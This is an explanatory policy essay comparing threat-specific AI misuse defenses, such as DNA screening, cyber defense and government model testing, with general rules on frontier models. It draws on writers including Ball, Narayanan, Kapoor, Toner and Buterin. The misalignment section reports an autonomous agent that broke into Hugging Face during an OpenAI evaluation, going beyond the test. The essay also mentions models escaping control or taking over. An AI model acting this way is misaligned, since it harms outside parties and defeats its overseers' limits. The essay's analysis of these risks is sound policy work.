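# Threat-specific defenses as an alternative to general rules for frontier AI models

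## What threat-specific measures and frontier model rules are

Governments can try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence by regulating AI models, by protecting what someone might attack with a model's help, or both. People disagree about whether doing the protective work well would make much of the regulation unnecessary.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They can do many different tasks, from writing software to answering chemistry questions, so their developers cannot know in advance everything users will do with them. General frontier model rules, such as licensing, mandatory safety testing and limits on release, apply to a developer because its model is highly capable, whatever people use it for. A threat-specific measure targets one kind of harm. The debate mostly concerns three of these measures. Companies that make synthetic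 DNA can screen orders to catch customers trying to buy the makings of a dangerous virus. Governments can fund cyber defense. They can also test models for a short list of national security dangers, such as skill at breaking into computer networks.

Many commentators who are optimistic about AI, or skeptical of regulating it, support those three measures and oppose the general rules.

### One misuse case, step by step

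Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes using an AI system. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) excludes accidents and incompetence from the term. It describes a "Misuse Chain" in which someone acquires the capabilities to do harm, the harm reaches its victims, and society responds. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts earlier, with a developer building a model and the model spreading to users. It also separates the initial harm from the larger damage that may follow.

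Before an attacker takes any step toward starting an epidemic, a developer has trained and released a model. Licensing, mandatory testing, government testing and release limits all apply during training and release, when nobody knows that this attacker exists.

If someone asks a model for help with a harmful task, the model may refuse, a filter may block the answer, or the developer may notice a run of suspicious questions and close the account. Any help that gets through matters only to the extent that it is more useful than a search engine or a textbook. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other resources. They can measure it by giving one group the internet and another group the internet plus a model. *AI Biorisk*, an early 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in his newsletter Hyperdimensional,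 cites a RAND study of this design that found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the two groups' attack plans. That result is old for this field. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

A person with advice on making a pathogen still needs materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill, and may have to order DNA from a company that synthesizes it. The whole sequence of steps, materials and targets is the attack pathway. A chokepoint is a step on that pathway that most attackers must pass and that somebody can watch or block. DNA screening treats the order as a chokepoint. Chemical weapons control offers a precedent. Anderljung and Hazell point out that most export rules in that field restrict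 the chemicals and their precursors, but not information about toxicity.

If the attack goes ahead, early detection, vaccines and working hospitals limit the damage. The police look for the culprit, and the prospect of punishment may deter future attackers.

A cyberattack has the same outline but almost no materials step. The attacker needs a computer, a model and a weakness in somebody else's software or staff, so most of the protection happens at the target. Bernardi and colleagues discuss spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a tailored message to trick an employee into giving up access. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train employees to recognize such messages, and let only a few of them open the most sensitive files. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that some of what a successful thief takes is useless.

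Bernardi and colleagues call measures on the model "capability-modifying" and everything downstream "adaptation". They compare the two to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also adjust to the warming that happens anyway. Anderljung and Hazell classify some measures differently. They count controls on chemicals and equipment as restrictions on capabilities, because an attacker's capabilities include things other than AI, while Bernardi and colleagues would call them adaptation. The important distinction for the present dispute is whether a measure acts on the model or on something else the attacker needs. Both papers favor using the two together, because restrictions on a model also limit its good uses (a filter on virology questions also blocks students) and downstream defenses are sometimes too weak to rely on alone.

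### The measures compared

| Measure | Who carries the duty | What triggers it | Does it work whichever model the attacker used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Companies that sell synthetic DNA | A customer's order | Yes, if the attacker has to order DNA |
| Cyber-defense spending | Government agencies and operators of networks, such as hospitals and utilities | A budget or a directive | Yes, though a stronger model may find flaws that defenders missed |
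| Government capability testing | Government testers, with developers giving access | A planned release of a model with strong capabilities in a listed area | No, only for models that the government tests |
| Licensing | The developer, which needs approval before release | Model capability or size above a legal threshold | No |
| Mandatory developer testing | The developer | Size of the model, or the developer's revenue or spending | No |
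| Release limits | The developer, under an order from an agency or court | A finding of grave risk, or a serious incident | No |

Government capability testing has features of both approaches. It is threat-specific in subject because it measures whether a model can perform particular dangerous tasks, but it acts on the model, as licensing does. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is largely responsible for this work. CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for risks that include cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The tests give officials and developers information, but they block nothing unless someone acts on the results.

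American policy in 2026 leans toward the measures in the top half of the table. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave agencies cyber-defense tasks and called for a voluntary framework under which developers show certain models to the government for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The framework covers models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the National Security Agency (NSA) sets. The order authorizes no mandatory licensing, although Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

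Members of Congress have proposed going further. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release for a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a scheme close to licensing, in which a developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill with duties that depend on size. According to the law firm Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft covers a developer only if its models are very large and it also passes one of two financial tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or annual AI research spending above $1 billion.

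That draft also shows that one statute can contain both kinds of intervention. Its testing and reporting duties are general, but to stop a release, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could foreseeably and soon cause a disaster with more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

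None of these proposals was law in late November 2026. Some members of both parties support mandatory frameworks for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because different parties control Congress and the White House.

### Misalignment, open weights and the offense-defense balance

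Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Unlike the epidemic example, it does not begin with a person who means harm. Bernardi and colleagues observe that some cases may not involve a user at all.

In a borderline case from July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during an internal OpenAI evaluation. The evaluation had prompted the models to attempt advanced hacking, but the break-in reached a real company outside the test. Two days after OpenAI disclosed it, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. But the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. Broadband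 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill as introduced might well not have covered it.

Open-weight models pose a different problem, which explains most of the "no" entries in the table. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stresses that such a release is irreversible and that the model's safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Users of an early version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code, according to Anderljung and Hazell. Weights that a developer keeps private can still be stolen or leaked. So a rule that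 binds every American developer does not stop an attacker who has already downloaded a capable model from somewhere else, though it can affect which models are available to download in the future.

The offense-defense balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Bengio and colleagues describe a shift toward defenders as one that makes attacks more expensive or less consequential. A model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers trying to exploit them and programmers trying to fix them. The balance depends on who gets the model first and how quickly the programmers can act. It may differ between software and biological viruses.

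People tend to favor one of two general strategies. Nonproliferation means preventing harm by restricting who can obtain a dangerous capability. Resilience is society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks, whatever tool the attacker uses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast the two in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count licenses for building or distributing powerful models as nonproliferation, along with export controls and bans on open weights.

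### Who the optimists are

"Optimist" is a loose label for several groups that support similar policies for different reasons. They became more visible as a bloc in 2024, when California's legislature debated a bill on the safety of large AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor write that some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their interests, while others were scholars and advocates for progress who thought the government was overstepping its authority.

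Narayanan and Kapoor represent the academics. They reject utopian forecasts about AI as firmly as catastrophic ones. They see AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, that will be transformative over decades and remain under the control of people and institutions. They call the risk of bioweapons real but the risk of catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They also worry a good deal about inequality, lost jobs and the concentration of power. They support some duties on developers, such as transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers.

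Market-minded policy writers care more about what a government can enforce and how much its rules would restrict freedom and science. In a 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, for example, Ball doubted that language models added much to the danger of bioweapons, and he thought software was the wrong thing to regulate in any case. But he still supported a fair amount of regulation. He wanted mandatory screening of DNA synthesis, export controls on synthesis equipment, and identity checks on the customers of data centers and remote-controlled laboratories. He also accepted binding standards for AI in particular fields such as medicine and finance. Economist bloggers such as Tyler Cowen, of George Mason University and the blog Marginal Revolution, hold similar views. Cowen has argued for pressing ahead with AI while conceding that nobody can foresee where it leads.

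Technology investors accept the label most readily and have the most money at stake. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, from the same year, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. But he granted that AI will help criminals and hostile states do harm, and proposed countering this with existing criminal law and defenses that use AI.

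Few of these people, then, deny all risk. They roughly agree that misuse is a problem worth spending money on, but disagree about how seriously to take misalignment and how much regulation of any kind to accept. Two questions determine whether their preferred measures could replace general rules. The first is whether each measure works against its own threat, for example whether screening catches dangerous orders and defenders fix their software before someone exploits it. The second is whether the measures together cover the threats that matter, including those no agency has listed and those that start with the AI system itself.

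## The case for defending targets instead of regulating models

In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned the US Senate that within two or three years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack. He wanted the government to regulate models somewhat as it regulates cars and airplanes. Dean Ball wrote *AI Biorisk*, his early 2024 post in Hyperdimensional, in response to proposals like this. He agreed that governments should guard against bioweapons, but thought they should do so at almost every point in the process except the AI model.

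### Enforcing rules on software

Ball treats software as a form of knowledge, and he doubts that a free country can stop knowledge from spreading. He considered what it would take to keep a determined terrorist away from useful biological models. Building a model takes computing power, data and software, and Ball deferred the question of computing power. Microsoft offered a free dataset with the genetic data of 2,504 people. Hugging Face hosted free models and the tools for adapting them. Researchers had trained CodonBERT, a language model that designs mRNA sequences, on just four graphics chips, and Ball estimated that doing the same on a cloud service would cost about $1,000. To keep all this from a terrorist, a government would have to take it off the internet for everyone, which Ball thought would require something like China's Great Firewall.

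Supporters of frontier rules usually answer that they only want to regulate a few large companies. Ball replies that those companies do not stay ahead for long. In late 2023, the French startup Mistral released an open model that matched the benchmark scores of OpenAI's 2022 model GPT-3.5 and was about a quarter of its size. Ball adds that someone planning a biological attack will not worry about a government fine.

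The remark about criminals proves less than it seems to, because frontier rules put duties on developers and don't rely on terrorists to obey them. DNA screening works the same way, since the company that sells the DNA follows the standard even if the terrorist wouldn't. Both depend on how easily an attacker can get around the law-abiding company. Someone refused by a chatbot can download an open-weight model instead, while someone refused by a DNA company has to find a careless competitor or get their own synthesis machine. Ball's case requires that getting around the company be harder for DNA than for software, which is plausible because nobody can copy a synthesis machine for free.

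Ball's list of ingredients also has a gap, because he set aside computing power, which is the expensive one and a large part of why so few companies can train a frontier model. His examples show that a rule on large developers cannot keep small, specialized models out of a terrorist's hands, but not that anyone could cheaply build a general-purpose model as good as the best ones. For models that good, such a rule might at least delay the spread of a dangerous capability. In the Mistral example, the lag was about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put the gap between frontier models and publicly available ones at a few months at most.

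Ball also objects to the way governments decide which models to cover. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. If a better design cuts the computing needed by 10 percent, it is unclear whether the limit should fall by 10 percent too, or what should happen if the design helps only some models. Nobody could say what made a model dangerous in biology, so Ball saw no good basis for choosing a limit at all.

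He was probably right that such limits become outdated, but a legislature can decide who a rule covers in other ways. Anthropic's draft bill, for instance, would base coverage on a company's revenue and research spending as well as the size of its models.

Ball's doubt that language models add much to the danger is the part of his post that has aged worst. He was writing about the models of early 2024, and he reasoned that because models learn from the internet, they should not produce new scientific insights on their own. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, scored in the 95th percentile of expert virologists on a test of virology skills, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The enforcement argument still holds because it depends on models being hard to contain, not on their being useless to attackers.

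### Controls on materials and on targets

Ball points out that ChatGPT can supply a recipe for an elaborate French dish without making the reader able to cook it. Making a pathogen also takes equipment, such as a machine that synthesizes DNA or RNA, which comes through specialized supply chains that a government can monitor. Strict rules on this equipment barely restrict anyone's freedom to speak, publish or do research. Ball therefore recommended controls ranging from DNA screening to identity checks at data centers, and called for diplomacy to get other countries to adopt them.

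Ball did not claim that these controls would remove all the risk, and he noticed one way AI could weaken them. Scientists can now run experiments in automated laboratories by sending commands in code, and models such as GPT-4 had already done so with little human help. If an attacker can hire a laboratory that way, they need less practical skill of their own, which makes the security of those laboratories more important than when he drew up his list.

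In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by arguing that whether a task is harmful depends on context that a model often lacks. A phishing attack, for example, involves scanning social media for personal details, picking targets, writing persuasive emails and using stolen passwords. The attacker's own software connects these steps, so a model asked only for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender works in marketing or fraud. Making it refuse such requests would keep criminals from using it this way but would also make it useless to honest customers who need these emails. Protections outside the model, such as email filters and browsers that block malicious sites, are therefore better.

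This argument is convincing for emails but less so for requests that are suspicious by themselves, such as detailed help with making a virus spread more easily. A developer can also get more context by looking at all of an account's requests, though an attacker can spread them over several accounts and companies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse has some value against casual attackers, but they deny that it can be the main defense.

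They also say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than it is an internet risk, because defenses against existing bioterrorism will work against the AI-assisted kind. That is true for any single DNA order. But a defense that misses a small share of attempts will let more through if AI increases the number of capable people trying. The defense may then need to be much better, or to be paired with an earlier measure that keeps the number of attempts down.

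Cyberattacks are harder to fit into Ball's argument because they involve almost no materials to control. Identity checks at data centers are the only measure on his list that would hinder a hacker, and hackers can avoid those by running a model on their own hardware. Extending the case from biology to software therefore requires a different argument, that defenders can protect the targets well enough.

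In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for defending targets on the history of the internet. When worms began spreading through networks and doing billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people who reported flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, automated their testing and got better at distributing fixes, and governments did not restrict access to computers. They add that defenders have already adapted to automated tools that find bugs far faster than people can. They acknowledge that, for a while, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and that government help with security might plausibly have reduced the harm. They expect AI to cause similar trouble, particularly for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

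### Andreessen's essay and the Action Plan

Marc Andreessen made a simpler version of the argument to the public in June 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published by his investment firm a16z. He dismisses four common fears about AI and accepts only the fear of misuse. He does not think restricting the technology is an option, because AI is "the easiest material in the world to come by – math and code". He says stopping its spread would take a totalitarian world government that watched every computer.

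He relies on criminal law because hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and building a bioweapon are already crimes, and legislators can ban any new harmful use. He wants defenders to use AI for cybersecurity, biological defense and finding terrorists. To counter fake videos, he suggests cryptographic signatures that let people prove they and their recordings are real. He ends the essay by asking governments to work with companies on defensive uses of AI in every area of risk and to let AI companies build as fast as they can.

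Andreessen's argument works best against a ban on AI, which is what he says his opponents want. Testing a few dozen models a year at large companies would not require a world government. His confidence in criminal law is also odd when applied to the worst attacks, since a person willing to start a pandemic may not fear prison, and a conviction afterwards would not undo the deaths. The defensive half of the essay is more useful but vague, because it names fields in which to use AI without mentioning DNA screening or government testing of models.

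The specific measures appeared together in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. Ball describes himself as its primary staff drafter in the *Biography* on his website. The plan called for requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It proposed a center under the Department of Homeland Security for sharing information about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure. It also assigned CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers.

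Most of the plan aimed to reduce regulation. It told agencies to find and remove rules that slow AI down, and to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding AI-related federal money. It encouraged developers to release open-weight models, and did not propose licensing frontier models or requiring developers to test them. The plan was close to what Ball had recommended in 2024, but added government testing.

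Later that year Ball explained his reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. He thinks a democratic government should mostly react to problems, and act early only when a problem is well defined. He gave the example of quantum computing. Mathematicians have very good reason to believe that a large quantum computer would break today's encryption, so governments and companies are already adopting replacements. He thought biosecurity and cybersecurity were somewhat more diffuse problems, but similar enough to justify early action.

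Ball discussed what the plan had achieved in Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview from June 2026. He estimated that 30 to 40 percent of his own to-do list was done after eleven months, and he picked out successes in nuclear energy, electricity grid connections and military adoption of AI.

### Resilience and the pressure toward wider controls

Narayanan and Kapoor have the most developed theory of why governments should prefer this approach. They borrow it from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who compare resilience with three other ways of governing a new technology: judging its risks in advance, restricting it as a precaution, and making companies pay for damage afterwards. All three are hard to do well with AI, because developers cannot foresee how people will use a model and courts may struggle to establish what caused a harm.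 Resilience also helps with shocks that nobody predicted, such as the theft of a model's weights.

Most of the policies they recommend under this heading make sense whatever one thinks about AI. These include early warning systems, more technical staff in government, and duties to report serious incidents. They concede that promoting competition and open-weight releases is an exception. It would help spread defensive tools and prevent any company from becoming too powerful, but it could also make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course, which is especially hard to do with open weights because a release can't be reversed.

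They consider restricting access fragile, however, writing in 2026 that "nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint." A thief could leak a model, or a researcher could find a much cheaper way to train one, leaving a society that had relied on scarcity with few other defenses. Restrictions might also leave a few companies supplying everyone, so that a flaw in one model would affect thousands of products. Similarly, worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

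This argument against relying on restrictions alone is hard to fault, but a government with good downstream defenses might still gain something by adding a rule on frontier developers. Ball's favorite remedy, DNA screening, has a similar weakness, since it is also a chokepoint and fails if attackers find a supplier that does not screen. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need another reason to oppose the additional rule. They worry that it would draw attention and money away from better defenses, but they worry more that it would expand.

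They develop this in their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor call such interventions "extraordinary" and identify them by three features. An extraordinary intervention restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened. It burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools someone else might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through emergency declarations or executive orders. Each feature is a matter of degree, and the more of them a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

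The test is useful, but it does not clearly separate rules on models from threat-specific ones. Mandatory DNA screening is precautionary, since no terrorist has yet caused a pandemic with mail-order DNA, and it burdens companies that have done nothing wrong. A law on frontier models that Congress debated and passed would not bypass normal government. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for screening therefore has to rest on the fact that it burdens the public less, since far fewer people order long stretches of DNA than use language models. Narayanan and Kapoor also rate some measures on models as mild. They place voluntary testing before release low on their scale, because it can give defenders time to prepare, and they describe export controls on AI chips as modest.

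Narayanan and Kapoor worry about what follows once a government tries to keep a capability scarce permanently. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It worked to some extent because a bomb requires enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable material. If open-weight models catch up within months, a government that wants to keep a capability scarce will have to restrict those models, then paid access to capable models, and perhaps eventually what researchers publish and where they work. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop. They add that powers a government takes on for AI may become permanent, because new technologies will keep arriving.

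Proponents' main precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the US government worried that software for scrambling messages would help criminals hide from the police. It restricted exports of the software, proposed that companies build in a way for officials to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and the executive branch eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping.

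The comparison with encryption is a good warning about how officials can misjudge a general-purpose technology. But encryption is mainly a protective tool, and officials feared losing the ability to monitor criminals, whereas a model that finds software flaws gives attackers a new way to do damage. An algorithm that fits on a T-shirt is also extremely hard to contain, while training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of money and hardware. The precedent therefore fits open-weight models after their release much better than it fits the companies that train frontier models.

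It is also evidence against the claim that controls keep growing, since in this case they shrank. The same is true of another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online, but the version that became law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Dynamite is a better example for their purposes. Terrorists used it widely after its invention, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that those attacks helped bring about an expansion of surveillance by the FBI.

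Events in June 2026 gave new support to the worry about escalation. President Trump's June 2 order described its testing program as voluntary, but within weeks it had become "de facto involuntary licensing", according to Ball in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The administration had withdrawn public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. An essay from AEI, a free-market think tank, likewise describes "an ad hoc licensing regime" and traces it to the alarm over Mythos, a model Anthropic unveiled in April.

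A measure that Narayanan and Kapoor had rated as mild in May led to something close to licensing in June. But officials did this without a statute or published criteria. Someone who dislikes the result could conclude that the government should leave models alone or, as Ball did, that Congress should specify what the government may and may not demand.

### How Ball's position has moved

Ball attacked SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, soon after its text appeared, in a post about the state's "effort to strangle AI". He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that later amendments had brought him closer to supporting it, though he still disliked its computing-power threshold and thought some of its liability provisions were premature. About a month after those amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball tried it and concluded that superhuman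 coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was not far off. That helped persuade him to support SB 53, the milder California bill that followed in 2025.

In the same interview, Ball abandoned the idea that only the criminal is responsible for misuse. "The terrorist is liable for the pandemic, and I look forward to suing them," he joked, before saying that AI companies have a duty to reduce well-known dangers. Andreessen puts more trust in existing criminal law. Ball still thought a model was unlikely to turn on humanity, though he did not rule it out.

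Ball also still wanted to wait before passing ambitious laws, because early rules tend to stick. His example was an AI system that learns new skills on the job. Developers might achieve this by giving a model a much longer working memory, which would change little for regulators. Or they might build models that keep altering their own weights as they work, which would pose different risks and call for different rules. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing him, objected that a government that waits for certainty may run out of time to build the institutions it needs. Wiblin added that an early law would let officials learn from their mistakes. Ball replied that he didn't trust his own predictions enough to impose them on everyone, and that other people should trust theirs less too. His caution is reasonable for detailed rules about technology that doesn't exist yet. It is a weaker argument against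 simple duties, such as publishing a safety plan, which he came to support.

By then Ball had a different idea of what a law should regulate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that frontier AI laws cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball has suggested identifying those developers by their research spending, which companies already track carefully for tax purposes. This avoids his earlier objection to computing thresholds. He had also designed a scheme in which developers could volunteer for oversight by government-authorized private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. They could still be sued if a model escaped their control and caused harm.

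When the administration began considering checks on new models in spring 2026, Ball and Kevin Frazier proposed a voluntary program in which CAISI would "kick the tires" before release, as Lawfare reported. After the June order, Ball went further with a plan that SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarizes. Congress would require developers to publish safety frameworks, as some state laws already do. Independent auditors would check whether each company follows its own framework and how it governs the use of AI to build better AI. The government would certify the auditors, much as it licenses accountants, but would not review models itself. SmarterX's founder, Paul Roetzer, wonders who would do the auditing, given that AI companies pay huge salaries to the people who could.

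Ball's objection to case-by-case approval had become partly economic. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball explains that a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. Every week of delay shortens that period, so on his account even a short review is expensive, and the 60 days that the American AI Security Act would permit could take up a good part of it. This cost is real, but whether a review is worthwhile also depends on how much damage it prevents.

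On July 6 Ball joined OpenAI to lead a team on frontier AI policy, including catastrophic risk. In *That Untravell'd World* (2026), his announcement of the move, he says that what he writes in his newsletter won't need the company's approval. He was still there in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). His proposals would govern his own employer, though he had published the main ones before he started.

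Ball still supports defending targets, opposes computing thresholds, and thinks officials are badly placed to approve models one at a time. But he now also wants a national law that imposes duties on frontier AI developers, whatever their customers use the models for. His 2024 argument about enforcement does not rule out such a law, because the law's purpose is no longer to keep software away from terrorists. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he says he expects developers to make many of the most important decisions about AI before release, while they are using new models internally to speed up their own research. A DNA company has no customer to screen at that stage.

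## The case for limiting or governing the models

By 2026 Ball accepted some duties on frontier developers, but he still expected much of the protection to come from controls elsewhere. Other writers want more controls on the models themselves. Some would withhold dangerous capabilities for a limited time so that defenders can prepare. Others want lasting rules because they think some dangers start with the model and can't be fixed anywhere else.

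### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for a temporary delay in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She begins with an argument common among people who worry about AI safety. AI is getting better at coding and science, so at some point it could make hacking critical infrastructure or releasing a new pathogen much easier. Some people will try, nobody can reliably stop them today, and one success could kill thousands or millions. Toner accepts these premises but rejects the conclusion that governments must keep the dangerous models out of most people's hands indefinitely.

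Toner's example of that conclusion is a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They want governments to track advanced chips and developers to lock down model weights, and they want safeguards that make models less useful to attackers. Toner is open to each measure as part of a broader strategy, but she doesn't think they can keep a capability scarce for long.

Her reason is that training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of performance gets much cheaper once somebody has reached it. A government can monitor the frontier by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but to monitor a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox in a garage, it has to watch more people every year. Terrorists need only a model that is good enough, so misuse is the harder kind of problem.

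Toner imagines what would have happened to nuclear controls if bombs had needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would have started with enrichment plants and ended up investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She expects permanent controls on AI to become more invasive and less effective in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor predict something similar. Toner says many supporters of open-source AI end the argument there, but that objection doesn't help a hospital protect itself from the better-equipped hackers it will soon face.

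Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. In cybersecurity, they could use this time to help utilities rework their defenses and to build the newest models' bug-finding skills into ordinary security software before attackers get the same skills. In biology, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and develop antivirals that work against many viruses. Much of this work does not involve AI. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

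A government or developer can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, which makes it end later, or by forecasting better, which makes it start earlier. Toner values the existing custom of keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which Toner considered enough warning to start preparing.

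But a delay helps only if defenders use it. If hospitals and utilities do nothing with the extra six months, the attack comes six months later and does the same damage. Toner also admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving defenders almost no warning. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil.

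Narayanan and Kapoor respond to proposals like this in a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, arguing that if restricting access gains only a few months, the urgent job is to improve defenses. Toner would agree, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that restrictions might help in the short run. The two sides differ mainly over open-weight models, which Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage and Toner would sometimes delay.

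Toner suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation want something close to her proposal. When she presses them, they often turn out to want a delay of a year or two, and to worry at least as much about AI taking over as about terrorists. She thinks they talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable, and that they lose credibility by doing so. Her own argument covers only misuse. People have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that adaptation would work in that case.

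### Defensive acceleration and its fallbacks

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, starts closer to the optimists. In 2023 he answered Andreessen's manifesto with an essay that praised technology in general but treated AI as a possible exception, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*. His philosophy, which he called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is that people should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and choose ones that don't require giving more power to a central authority. His examples include clean indoor air, vaccines that hospitals anywhere could make from published instructions, and more secure computers. He thinks easy defense protects freedom as well as lives, because people who cannot defend themselves tend to end up under a strong protector.

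The 2023 essay contained little about slowing anything down. AI safety researchers told Buterin that his plan would be fine if the world had fifty years. But they warned that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, might be three years away, and that AI far beyond human ability might follow three years later. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin calls this the most compelling criticism he received and asks what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the world had perhaps five years.

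Buterin was still wary of the proposed rules. SB 1047, the California bill, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He didn't think it threatened open-source developers, since few of them spent that much, but he thought it was tied too closely to the technology of the day. DeepSeek had since trained a very good model for about $6 million, and with OpenAI's o1 some of the cost had moved from training a model to running it. He also considered militaries the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and governments usually exempt their militaries from safety rules.

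Buterin's first fallback is legal liability. He would prefer to put it on users, who decide what an AI system does, but some users are anonymous or have too little money to pay for a catastrophe. He thinks people can overstate this problem, because a developer's average customer is big enough to be held liable. Still, he takes it seriously enough to accept liability for the companies that build models or offer them as a service, too. He also proposes holding owners responsible for equipment that an AI system takes over while causing a catastrophe, which would give companies with badly secured servers a strong reason to fix them.

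If that were not enough, Buterin would accept a "soft pause" that would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. In the most elaborate version, every industrial AI machine would contain a trusted chip that shuts it down unless it receives three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures would apply to every machine at once, so a government could not quietly exempt its own army. The scheme would not cover consumer laptops.

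This is a far more drastic power than licensing, and it fits poorly with a philosophy built on distrust of central authority. Because a machine would need all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could switch off most of the world's AI. The pause would also shut down many of the AI systems that defenders were using to find software flaws or design vaccines, when they most needed to work quickly. Manufacturers would have to install the chips well before anyone knew whether an emergency was coming.

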